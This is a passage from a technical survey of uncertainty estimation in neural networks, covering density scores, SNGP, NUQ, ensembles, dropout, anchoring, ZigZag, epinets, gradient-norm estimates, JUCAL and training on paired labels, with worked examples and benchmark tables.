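| ImageNet, ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O, VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

Density also helped in active learning when most of the available images were ambiguous. With a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, a model trained on images selected by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while one trained on images selected by softmax entropy never got much above 50%.

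### Feature collapse

The VGG-16 network in the last row of the table has no residual connections, and its density is barely better than chance. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute such failures to feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Classification encourages this because a classifier can discard information that doesn't help distinguish the classes. If one input variable determines the class, the network can ignore a second one, and an input with an absurd value of the second variable then gets the same features as an ordinary input.

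van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of the training data.

Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances. A weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of s, its largest singular value. At each training step, the method estimates s and replaces W with cW/s if s exceeds a chosen bound c. This stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. It does not prevent collapse, because a layer whose weights are all zero also satisfies the bound.

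Residual connections supply the missing half. A residual block adds its input to its output, so it computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most α, and α is below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

Two different inputs therefore cannot map to the same point. Over B blocks, the bounds become (1 − α)ᴮ and (1 + α)ᴮ. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance can shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold, so the guarantee is weak even when it holds.

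In practice it usually doesn't hold strictly. Image networks output fewer features than they take in pixels, so they must lose some information. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) consider exact preservation impossible and probably undesirable. A very tight bound pushes each block towards copying its input, which limits what it can learn. Liu, Padhy and colleagues therefore tune c on validation data, but the lower bound vanishes once α reaches 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales features between layers, can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretch factors of up to about 12 in trained networks and extended the constraint to those layers.

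Bounding the weights is also in tension with the theory's assumption that distance reflects meaningful differences between inputs. It preserves something closer to pixel distance, which features were meant to replace.

The experimental evidence suggests that constraining the features helps, but it does not isolate the effect of the constraint. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' comparison, a Gaussian process on unconstrained features had an AUROC of 0.498 at telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, and one on constrained features had 0.959. However, the unconstrained network was a VGG-19 and the constrained one a Wide-ResNet, so the architecture changed too. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone may account for part of the benefit.

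### SNGP, a distance-aware output layer

An ordinary output layer computes class scores that are linear in the features, so confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, even far from any training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP constrains the hidden layers as above and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises as the features move away from those of the training examples.

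Liu and colleagues, who present the full version, justify this with a worst-case argument. If the label of an input outside the training domain could be anything, the safest prediction is the one with the lowest worst-case loss. With two classes and the Brier score, predicting p for the first class gives a loss of either p² or (1 − p)², and the larger of these is smallest at p = 0.5. They concede that the labels of real inputs are not always this unpredictable. For example, a pickup truck may be missing from the training data, but "truck" is still a sensible answer.

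An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. SNGP instead passes the features through fixed random cosine functions to get a list φ, followed by a linear layer with learned weights β. After training, it fits a Gaussian posterior to β. For two classes, the inverse of that posterior's covariance matrix V is

V⁻¹ = τI + Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, τ comes from the prior, and the sum runs over the training examples with their predicted probabilities p. The variance of the score for a new input is v = φᵀVφ, which is low if many training examples have a similar φ. The network then divides the score by √(1 + πv/8) before turning it into a probability. A score of 3 gives 95% when v is 0 but only 73% when v is 20.

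SNGP therefore still has a weight posterior, but only over the last layer, and it treats all the hidden weights as known. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) accordingly describes it as capturing model uncertainty only partially. SNGP also outputs a single set of probabilities, and Mukhoti and colleagues point out that it does not directly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

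Another weakness of the approximation is that β has finitely many weights, so enough data will determine all of them and shrink the variance everywhere, including where there are no data. van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a curve with a gap in its training inputs. SNGP's uncertainty inside the gap was wide with 1,000 points, but with a million points from the same distribution it was as narrow there as in the regions with data. Their method, DUE, uses a different approximation that stayed uncertain in the gap.

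### Counting neighbours with NUQ

The density in DDU has a different problem with the amount of data. It integrates to one however large the training set is, so recording every training example twice would leave the score unchanged. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, bring the number of examples back in. Their method, NUQ, estimates the probability η of a label from the labels of nearby training examples in feature space, giving closer neighbours more weight. For two classes,

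aleatoric = min(η, 1 − η)

epistemic = 2√(2/π) × √(η(1 − η) / n)

Here n, the effective number of neighbours, is the number of training examples times their density at the input, divided by a constant that depends on the weighting. The aleatoric part is the error rate of the best possible classifier. The epistemic part approximates an upper bound on the extra errors from estimating η. With η = 0.9, the aleatoric part is 0.1, and the epistemic part is 0.05 when n is 100 and 0.24 when n is 4. Both parts are probabilities of error, so adding them makes sense.

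The formula as written fails when all the neighbours have the same label. The estimate of η is then 0 or 1, so the epistemic part is zero even if the neighbours are few and far away.

The neighbour-based density is more flexible than one Gaussian per class, which appears to matter most when data is complicated or scarce. On CIFAR-100, NUQ did better with a Gaussian density, and its results were then almost the same as DDU's. On two collections of unusual images for an ImageNet network, NUQ with a neighbour-based density had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.824, against 0.801 and 0.741 for DDU. DDU also did worse than plain softmax confidence on some text tasks with very little training data, where its Gaussians fit poorly.

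### What distance leaves out

All these scores assume that a network's predictions are more reliable where there is more training data nearby. But a function can be harder to learn in some regions than in others. Jiménez and colleagues' ensemble, for example, failed only on the rapidly oscillating side of a curve. If the training inputs were equally dense on both sides, a density score would assign both sides the same epistemic uncertainty. NUQ has the same limitation, since its epistemic part depends on the noise and the number of neighbours but not on how quickly η changes between them.

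A density is also on a different scale from an entropy, so the two can't meaningfully be added. Like the evidence in posterior networks, the density changes if the features are rescaled. Its logarithm can be any real number, whereas the entropy of ten class probabilities always lies between 0 and 2.3 nats. DDU can therefore rank inputs by familiarity, but it can't measure what share of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

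An input can also be close to the training data and still combine its features in an unfamiliar way. Suppose the inputs in a class have three features, each either −1 or 1, and that in training their product is always 1, with the four possible combinations equally common. Every feature then has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. The fitted Gaussian gives all eight combinations the same squared Mahalanobis distance, 3, although half of them never occur in training. The distance misses this pattern because the Gaussian's covariance describes only relations between pairs of features, and the pattern involves all three.

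### Recent evidence on feature geometry

The 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues tested both DDU and SNGP on larger images. "Near" images show classes that resemble the training classes, and "far" images look very different. The AUROCs are averages over three runs:

| | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
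| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

DDU still does well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it scores almost 0.1 lower than the ordinary network on near images. One would expect this if the features of new classes overlap with those of similar old ones, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Hofman and colleagues also fine-tuned their ImageNet networks from standard pretrained weights, which may disadvantage methods meant to shape the features throughout training.

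Their active learning results are more damaging. On a synthetic tabular dataset with five classes, choosing the lowest-density examples gave an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 88% for random choice. The lowest-density examples are unusual, and labeling them may teach the network little about typical inputs. On a tabular dataset of handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10, choosing by density beat random choice by one to two percentage points. The success on ambiguous digits therefore depended a lot on which examples were in the pool.

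Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, studied which features suit a Mahalanobis score, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. A plain Mahalanobis score on the last features had an average AUROC of 0.679, well below the 0.867 of softmax confidence. Ray's full method combines features from an early and a late layer and scales them to unit length. It then feeds the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest class mean and the softmax entropy into a small extra network. This method reached 0.948, against 0.883 for an ensemble of five.

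Better geometry is only one possible reason for the improvement. The extra network was trained on house numbers and noise, which are two of the three test categories, and the plain score came from a weaker classifier, with 87% accuracy instead of 93%. The unrelated CIFAR-100 classes are a fairer test because they were not used in training. On these, the full method reached 0.908, the ensemble 0.878 and the plain score 0.575.

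Ray's main claim is that making classes more compact hurts detection. Adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each example's features towards its class centre, raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The claim is plausible, since discarding variation that is useful for detection can improve classification. But the comparison used one random seed, and the AUROC with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across five seeds, not much less than the 0.012 drop.

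## Using disagreement under sampled perturbations as the epistemic part

A distance score has no second-order distribution behind it, so neither the entropy nor the variance decomposition applies to it. Methods based on sampled perturbations build such a distribution by disturbing the network or its input and recording how the prediction changes:

1. Draw a random change to the training data, the starting weights, the trained weights, the input or an added noise variable.
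2. Compute the prediction under that change.
3. Repeat N times.
4. Treat the N predictions as draws from the second-order distribution and apply a decomposition.

The epistemic part is the disagreement between the predictions, and its size depends on what is perturbed and how strongly. Small perturbations usually move the prediction in proportion to their size, so doubling them quadruples the epistemic variance, even with the same network and data. The procedure directly measures sensitivity, which equals ignorance only if it shrinks with more data as ignorance does. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, an estimate from n tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, so ten times as many tosses should cut the epistemic variance to a tenth. The number of sampled perturbations also matters, since two samples can't give a mutual information above ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

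### Random seeds and resampled data

A deep ensemble varies the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, while a bootstrap ensemble varies the training data. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) list batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate among the other choices that affect how much the members disagree, and note that developers usually set these without considering disagreement.

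Jain and Bates give a frequentist account of how much disagreement there should be. For a yes-or-no outcome, a correct model and plenty of data, they show that the Bayesian mutual information is approximately

V / (2p(1 − p))

where V is the variance of the predicted probability over repeated draws of the training data. For a coin, V is p(1 − p)/n, so the formula gives 1/(2n). After 100 tosses that is 0.005 nats, the same as for Beta(50,50) in the earlier table. The denominator means that the same variance counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain. A V of 0.0025 gives 0.005 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.014 at p = 0.9.

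The method estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between models retrained on reweighted data. On a logistic regression with two weights, 100 retrained models gave nearly the same estimate as Markov chain Monte Carlo.

For deep networks, they trained a whole ensemble on each reweighted dataset. Disagreement between networks with the same data and different seeds gives the seed part of the epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement between the averages for different datasets gives the data part. They then compared both with an ordinary deep ensemble trained on the full data. The middle columns show the slopes of lines fitted across test inputs:

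| Task | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation, ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ensemble therefore captures most of the seed part. The close match is expected because both estimates come from almost the same calculation. The link to Bayesian mutual information is weaker. The theorem assumes that the weights have a single best setting. If training always found that setting, the seed would make no difference, so the theorem justifies only the data part, which is smaller.

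Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This makes sense for the averaged prediction, since averaging ten members cuts the variance due to seeds to about a tenth. But the usual epistemic estimate measures disagreement between individual members, which adding members doesn't reduce. A user who follows this advice will get a better prediction with about the same reported uncertainty.

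Much of the practical success of ensembles also comes from better predictions. In Hofman and colleagues' active learning tests on CIFAR-10, ensembles that chose new examples at random matched a single network that chose the examples where its top two classes were closest.

### Dropout at a fixed rate

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) interpret dropout samples as approximate draws from a weight posterior. A simple model shows why Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected to this interpretation when the dropout rate is fixed in advance.

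Suppose a model predicts the same number for every input by adding up 100 weights, and dropout removes each weight with probability one half. The outcomes have an average of 10 and a noise variance of 1. Squared error is lowest when every weight is 0.198. About 50 weights remain each time, so the predictions average 9.9 and have a variance of 0.98. The number of outcomes doesn't affect the best weights, so the estimated epistemic variance is 0.98 after ten outcomes and after ten million, whereas the variance of an average of n outcomes is 1/n.

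Osband raised this kind of objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues cite that paper when they write that dropout can be a very poor approximation to the posterior.

A Bayesian can reply that the dropout rate is part of the approximation and should be fitted to the data. This works in the simple model, where a rate of 1% gives the right variance after 100 outcomes and a rate of 0.1% gives the right variance after 1,000. A variant called concrete dropout learns the rate during training. Fitting the rate answers the objection to dropout as a method, but people commonly choose the rate in advance, and it then has the same arbitrary role as the penalty weight in evidential learning.

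Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, run a network 100 times with dropout and choose the Dirichlet distribution that matches the mean and variance of the predicted class's probability. They set the dropout rate to 0.4 for handwritten digits and 0.25 for a table of Titanic passengers. Their score, the number of classes divided by the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, separates test digits from pictures of clothing well, with medians of 0.33 and 19.19. However, the digit score corresponds to about 30 imaginary observations, and a different dropout rate would have changed that number even with the same training images.

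### Changing the input

A perturbation can also alter the input instead of the network, for example by cropping a photograph, adding noise to it, or rewording a language model's prompt. The meaning of the spread then depends on why the input was changed. If cropping can't change the correct label, disagreement between the predictions for two crops is epistemic, because it shows something the network has failed to learn. If the added noise imitates the error of a measuring instrument, the spread shows how much the outcome could vary for a given reading, and more training data will not remove it. Hofman and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ayhan and Berens that, according to its title, uses augmented inputs to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

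Anchoring changes the input in a less obvious way. In *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) first trained several networks from the same starting weights, subtracting a different constant c from all the inputs each time. The shift removes no information, but the networks still disagreed, especially far from the training data. The paper explains this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training a very wide network on one input affects its prediction for another. For ordinary networks, this kernel changes when all the inputs shift, so each shift produces a slightly different fitted function.

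Δ-UQ compresses this ensemble into one network. In training, it pairs each input x with a random training example c, called the anchor, and gives the network the pair (c, x − c), which requires enlarging only the first layer. At test time, the network predicts the outcome for the same x with each of 10 to 20 anchors. Δ-UQ takes the average of these outputs as its prediction and their standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty.

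Since x is always the sum of the two parts of the pair, a network could learn to add them and ignore the anchor. A linear model with an intercept does this if it trains on every combination of inputs and anchors, so its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero whether it has seen three noisy examples or three million. The method therefore needs a nonlinear network and training that makes predictions consistent across anchors near the data but not elsewhere. Thiagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that training for consistency reduces the variety of functions a single network can represent.

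In their experiments, anchoring worked well:

- **Blurred images.** A 50-layer ImageNet network had to distinguish heavily blurred photographs from clear ones. Anchoring had an AUROC of 0.975, against 0.964 for dropout and 0.955 for a deep ensemble. Training included random changes to the anchors, such as blurring, so blur was not entirely new to the network.
- **Search for a maximum.** In 20 tests, a learner looked for the highest point of a function by choosing where to evaluate it next. Anchoring came first every time. The average rank was 2.95 for a five-member ensemble and 3.0 for dropout.

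The search results are better evidence of useful epistemic uncertainty, because the task required choosing where new data would help. The tests began with only five or ten points, so they provide little evidence about whether the spread shrinks correctly in large datasets.

In *Δ-UQ*, an earlier version of the method, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2021) interpreted the spread as including inherent noise and called it total uncertainty. The 2022 paper calls it epistemic uncertainty. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) extends anchoring to graph neural networks, and one of its variants works with a pretrained network.

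### Feeding a prediction back as input

Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues (2022), in *ZigZag*, use two predictions and no random sampling. Their network has a second input with room for an answer. Training shows it every example twice, once with zeros in that place and once with the correct answer, and asks for the correct answer both times. At test time there are two steps:

1. Predict y₀ from the input and zeros.
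2. Predict y₁ from the input and y₀.

The distance between y₀ and y₁ is the uncertainty score. If y₀ is right, the input to the second pass resembles a training example, and the network should return about the same answer. If y₀ is wrong, the network receives a combination that was not in its training data, and its output is likely to be different. On handwritten digits and CIFAR images, the score's correlation with the actual loss was above 0.9.

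Durasov and colleagues say that the score rises both for unfamiliar inputs and for noisy outcomes, so it is closer to a measure of total uncertainty. With a fair coin, for example, the first prediction is 0.5 for each side, but the answers in training were always heads or tails, so the second pass gets an unfamiliar input even after a million tosses. The score also depends on the network not learning simply to copy the answer it receives. If it did, the training loss for the second pass would be zero, and so would every uncertainty score.

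### Epinets

Osband, Wen and colleagues add the randomness through a separate variable. An epinet is a small network attached to an ordinary one, the base network. It takes the base network's features φ and a list z of random Gaussian numbers, called the epistemic index. Its output is added to the base network's logits:

logits = base(x) + learned(φ, z) + prior(φ, z)

Each new z gives a new prediction, and the spread of these predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. The base network runs once for each input, and the much smaller epinet runs once for each z. Gradients from the epinet do not change the base network's features.

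The prior part is a network with random weights that never change. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer had proposed such a part for ensembles in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because the bootstrap has no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data. If a coin's first three tosses all land heads, every resampled dataset contains only heads, so every member of a bootstrap ensemble predicts heads with certainty.

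Training minimises the usual classification loss, plus a penalty on large weights, over random values of z. The learned part starts close to zero, so at first the predictions vary with the prior part. To fit the training labels for every z, the learned part has to cancel that variation. Far from the training data it doesn't have to, so the predictions continue to vary.

The prior part is not enough when outcomes are noisy. For regression, Osband and colleagues therefore describe a second source of variation, noise added to each training outcome. This noise is a fixed function of z, so each z corresponds to a slightly different dataset. They prove that a linear epinet trained this way approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the number of components in z grows.

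The estimation of a single average shows what each source contributes. Suppose the noise variance and the prior variance are both 1. After n outcomes, the variance over z is:

| Outcomes | From the prior part, 1/(n + 1)² | From noise on the outcomes, n/(n + 1)² | Total, equal to the Bayesian variance, 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
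| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The total shrinks exactly as it should. At the start, all of it comes from the prior part, but after 99 outcomes, 99% comes from the added noise. For classification, the counterpart to adding noise is leaving out some training examples for each z. Osband and colleagues did not do this in their ImageNet experiments because identical images in such benchmarks almost always have the same label. With noisier labels, an epinet trained on the ordinary loss alone would probably be too confident.

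### What joint predictions reveal

A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of several outcomes. Osband and colleagues use it to test epistemic uncertainty, which a single prediction can't reveal. Networks A and B from the first worked example illustrate the idea. A always predicts 0.5 for heads, while B is equally divided between 0.9 and 0.1. Both give a single toss a 50% chance of heads. For two tosses of the same coin, A gives two heads a probability of 0.5² = 0.25, and B gives

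(0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.41

The probabilities of ten heads in a row are 0.001 and 0.17. Under B, the tosses are correlated because the first toss provides information about the coin. In general, the probability of two heads is E[p²] = m² + Var(p), where m is the average prediction and Var(p) is the epistemic variance, here 0.16.

A loss on joint predictions can therefore reward the right amount of spread. The table gives the expected logarithmic loss in nats for two collections of coins that look identical to the networks:

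| | One toss, A | One toss, B | Two tosses, A | Two tosses, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coin is fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.650 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.165 |

The networks have the same expected loss on one toss, but on two tosses the network with the right belief about the coins has a lower expected loss. This does not contradict the impossibility results for second-order losses, because those results only cover losses computed on one label at a time.

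The same principle applies to different inputs if the network's errors on them are related. Osband and colleagues prove that a system with a small loss on single predictions can still make decisions no better than random guesses, whereas a sufficiently small joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions. They use the joint loss only for evaluation and train the epinet on one label at a time. The shared index z creates the dependence between its predictions.

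On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added epinets with 30-component indices to pretrained networks and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 networks. The epinet barely changed the error on single predictions, but its joint loss was much lower than that of the 100-network ensemble, and the base network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. The epinet also beat dropout and SNGP, even after they had tuned both for joint loss.

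This advantage may not carry over to other tasks. In Ray's CIFAR-10 experiments, an epinet had an average AUROC of 0.875 for detecting unfamiliar images, and dropout had 0.873. Both scores fell between those of the ordinary network and the five-member ensemble, which were less than 0.02 apart. The networks also differed in accuracy, from 87% for the ordinary network to 95% for the ensemble.

### Gradient norms in place of samples

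Running a large language model many times for each answer is expensive. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, replace the samples with a formula. Let g be the gradient of a predicted probability p with respect to the weights. A small change δ in the weights changes the prediction by about gᵀδ. If the changes have covariance matrix C, the variance of the prediction is gᵀCg. Grünefeld and colleagues set C to the identity matrix, as if all weights were independent and equally uncertain, which gives

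epistemic = ‖g‖²

aleatoric = p(1 − p)

Apart from a scale factor, this is the result of adding tiny independent noise to every weight and averaging over infinitely many samples. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

They defend the identity matrix on the grounds that the alternatives can be worse. A better estimate of C needs the training data, which developers of language models rarely release, and other text may give a biased estimate. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this on a classifier of messages from 20 newsgroups. The identity matrix gave uncertainty rankings that had a correlation of 0.979 with those from the full data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 when C was estimated from a single group of topics. The single-group estimates also understated uncertainty on that group's own topics.

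On small classification problems, the rank correlation between the gradient estimates and Markov chain Monte Carlo ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On one problem with two classes arranged in rings, the correlation was lower for medium-sized networks than for very small ones but recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. Curved regression problems were harder. On one, the gradient norm reached a correlation of 0.81, while a Laplace approximation, which estimates C from the training data, reached 0.97.

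The formula's estimate of epistemic uncertainty does not shrink as data increases. Suppose one weight determines a coin's probability of heads, p, through the logistic function. The gradient of p with respect to the weight is p(1 − p), so the estimate for a fair coin is 0.25² = 0.0625 after any number of tosses. The correct variance after n tosses is 0.25/n, which equals 0.0625 only when n = 4. A scale factor could correct the estimate for one coin. But if a model has separate weights for two fair coins, one tossed ten times and the other 10,000 times, no common factor could correct both, because the formula gives them the same epistemic uncertainty.

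Grünefeld and colleagues accept that the scale is unknown, so the ratio of the epistemic part to the aleatoric part has no absolute meaning. They also found that scores do not transfer between models. A classifier trained to predict correct answers from the uncertainty estimates of three language models did no better than chance on a fourth.

Within one model, the estimates can still rank answers. With four language models, Grünefeld and colleagues measured how well different scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The figures are average AUROCs:

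| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling methods. But most of its success came from the aleatoric estimate, which needs no gradient. The epistemic estimate was close to chance on factual recall, where a model can be equally confident in right and wrong answers.

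### Rescaling both parts after training

If the strength of the perturbation is arbitrary, one can correct it afterwards with labelled data. JUCAL does this for an ensemble of classifiers with two constants. Let f be one member's logits and f̄ the average over all members. The new logits are

[f̄ + c₂(f − f̄)] / c₁

Raising c₁ makes every member less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric part. Raising c₂ moves the members further apart, which increases the epistemic part. The method tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair whose average prediction has the lowest log loss on held-out examples.

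Consider a two-class problem and an ensemble with two members. On one input, both members have a logit difference of 3, and on another they have 4 and 2. The average probabilities are almost the same, 0.95 and 0.93. Setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3 leaves the first average at 0.95, but changes the logit differences on the second input to 6 and 0, which lowers its average to 0.75. Ordinary temperature scaling can't make only the second prediction less certain, because it divides the logits of the average prediction by one constant.

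Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. The ensembles contained 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with temperature scaling. The calibration took a few minutes on ordinary processors.

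These results support the calibrated average prediction more directly than the split between noise and model uncertainty. Suppose two members predict 0.9 and 0.1. Halving c₂ from 1 to 0.5 changes these predictions to 0.75 and 0.25 and cuts the epistemic share of the variance from 64% to 25%. But the average is still 0.5, so the loss at that input is the same for either label. The held-out labels can determine c₂ only through other inputs, on the assumption that one pair of constants suits all inputs. JUCAL also can't reveal a mistake that all members share, because multiplying a disagreement of zero by c₂ still gives zero.

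The epistemic estimate was lower with the full training set than with a tenth of it on all six tasks for the ensembles of 50, and on five of the six for the ensembles of five. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. Heiss and colleagues say more research is needed on comparing the size of these estimates across datasets and ensembles, for instance to decide where more data would help most.

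## Learning the split from repeated labels

Two independently drawn labels for the same input make it possible to measure the spread around a network's average prediction there, whereas a single label can test only the average.

Suppose a network can't tell inputs whose true probability of a positive label is 0.9 from inputs where it is 0.1, and the two kinds are equally common. The network predicts 0.5 for all of them. Half of all single labels are positive, exactly as for fair coins, but pairs of labels behave differently:

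| | Both positive | One of each | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

As with joint predictions for two coin tosses, the excess of 0.41 over 0.5² = 0.25 is the epistemic variance, 0.16. Pairs of labels also give the aleatoric variance, which is half the rate at which the two labels disagree, because labels at an input with true probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The aleatoric variance is 0.25 for the coins and 0.09 for the mixture. These variances match those of networks A and B in the first worked example, but are computed from labels instead of the networks' own samples.

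Two labels per input are enough, because the averages are taken over the whole group. Given the mean of 0.5, 100 pairs estimate the epistemic variance with a standard error of about 0.02. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* uses the example of X-ray scans for which a model gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Two doctors who label the same scan will disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous, but will always agree if the scans are a mix of clear cases that the model failed to separate.

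Epistemic uncertainty in this sense covers every difference between inputs that the network misses, whether because of too little data, a small network or strong regularisation. It therefore includes the bias that Jiménez and colleagues found missing from ensembles' uncertainty estimates, since a mistake shared by all ensemble members still affects how often pairs of labels agree.

### Training a network on pairs

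Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method:

1. Collect two independent labels for each training input.
2. Train the network to predict the pair, using the ordinary logarithmic loss. An image classifier with ten classes can output a 10 × 10 table of probabilities. A language model can predict one answer and then the other, with the first answer already in its context.
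3. For a new input, compute p(y), the probability of y as the first answer, and p(y | y), the probability of y as the second answer when the first was also y.
4. Report the epistemic variance, V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)].

For the mixture above, a positive first label raises the probability of a positive second label from 0.5 to 0.82, as it did for network B, so V = 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. For fair coins, the first label doesn't change this probability, so V is 0. The paper's title compares the network to a student who copies from a neighbour only when unsure.

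ZigZag also feeds an answer back into the network, but during training that answer is the target label itself, so copying it is always right. Here the two labels are independent, so a network that predicted the second toss of a fair coin by copying the first would be wrong half the time. The loss therefore rewards using the first label only as far as it helps predict the second.

Johnson and colleagues aim for a property they call second-order calibration. Ordinary calibration requires the predicted probabilities to equal the average true probabilities over the inputs that the network treats alike. Second-order calibration also requires the reported variances and covariances to equal those of the true probabilities over the same inputs. They prove that predicting pairs of labels with ordinary calibration is equivalent to predicting single labels with second-order calibration. The impossibility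 results for single labels do not apply because the loss uses two labels at once.

### What calibrated pairs guarantee

If the pair predictions are calibrated, V equals the average squared error of the predicted probability over inputs with the same output. By Chebyshev's inequality, for any β between 0 and 1, at most a share β of these inputs have a true probability more than √(V/β) away from the predicted one. With V = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of the inputs have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction. With V = 0.16 and the same β, the distance is 1.8, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

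For text, Johnson and colleagues divide the two probabilities instead, C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y), and call the result a confidence. They prove that the chance of a response that the true process would never produce is at most 1 − C on average. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all ten values of a digit, and people state the digit in four equally common ways. Each sentence then has a probability of 1/40 as the first answer and 1/4 as the second answer if the first was the same sentence. C is therefore 0.1, and the bound of 0.9 is exactly the error rate. The four phrasings divide both probabilities by four, so they don't change the ratio.

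Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also give a correction for yes-or-no outcomes. Let q be the predicted probability and y₁ and y₂ the two labels, each 0 or 1. Because the labels are independent, the expected value of

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

at an input is (p − q)², the squared error of the prediction. This is the excess risk that DEUP estimates for squared loss, without a noise estimate to subtract. Averaging such products over a held-out set of pairs shows how much to widen the intervals, whatever the predictor. The price can be high: their one-dimensional demonstration used a million held-out pairs.

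### Results on images, text and navigation

To test the size of an epistemic estimate, one needs to know the true label probabilities. CIFAR-10H comes close, because more than 50 people labelled each of its 10,000 images. Johnson and colleagues pretrained networks on a related dataset with three labels per image, used half of CIFAR-10H for training and validation, and tested on the other half. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image. The figures are sums over classes, averaged over eight runs:

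| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
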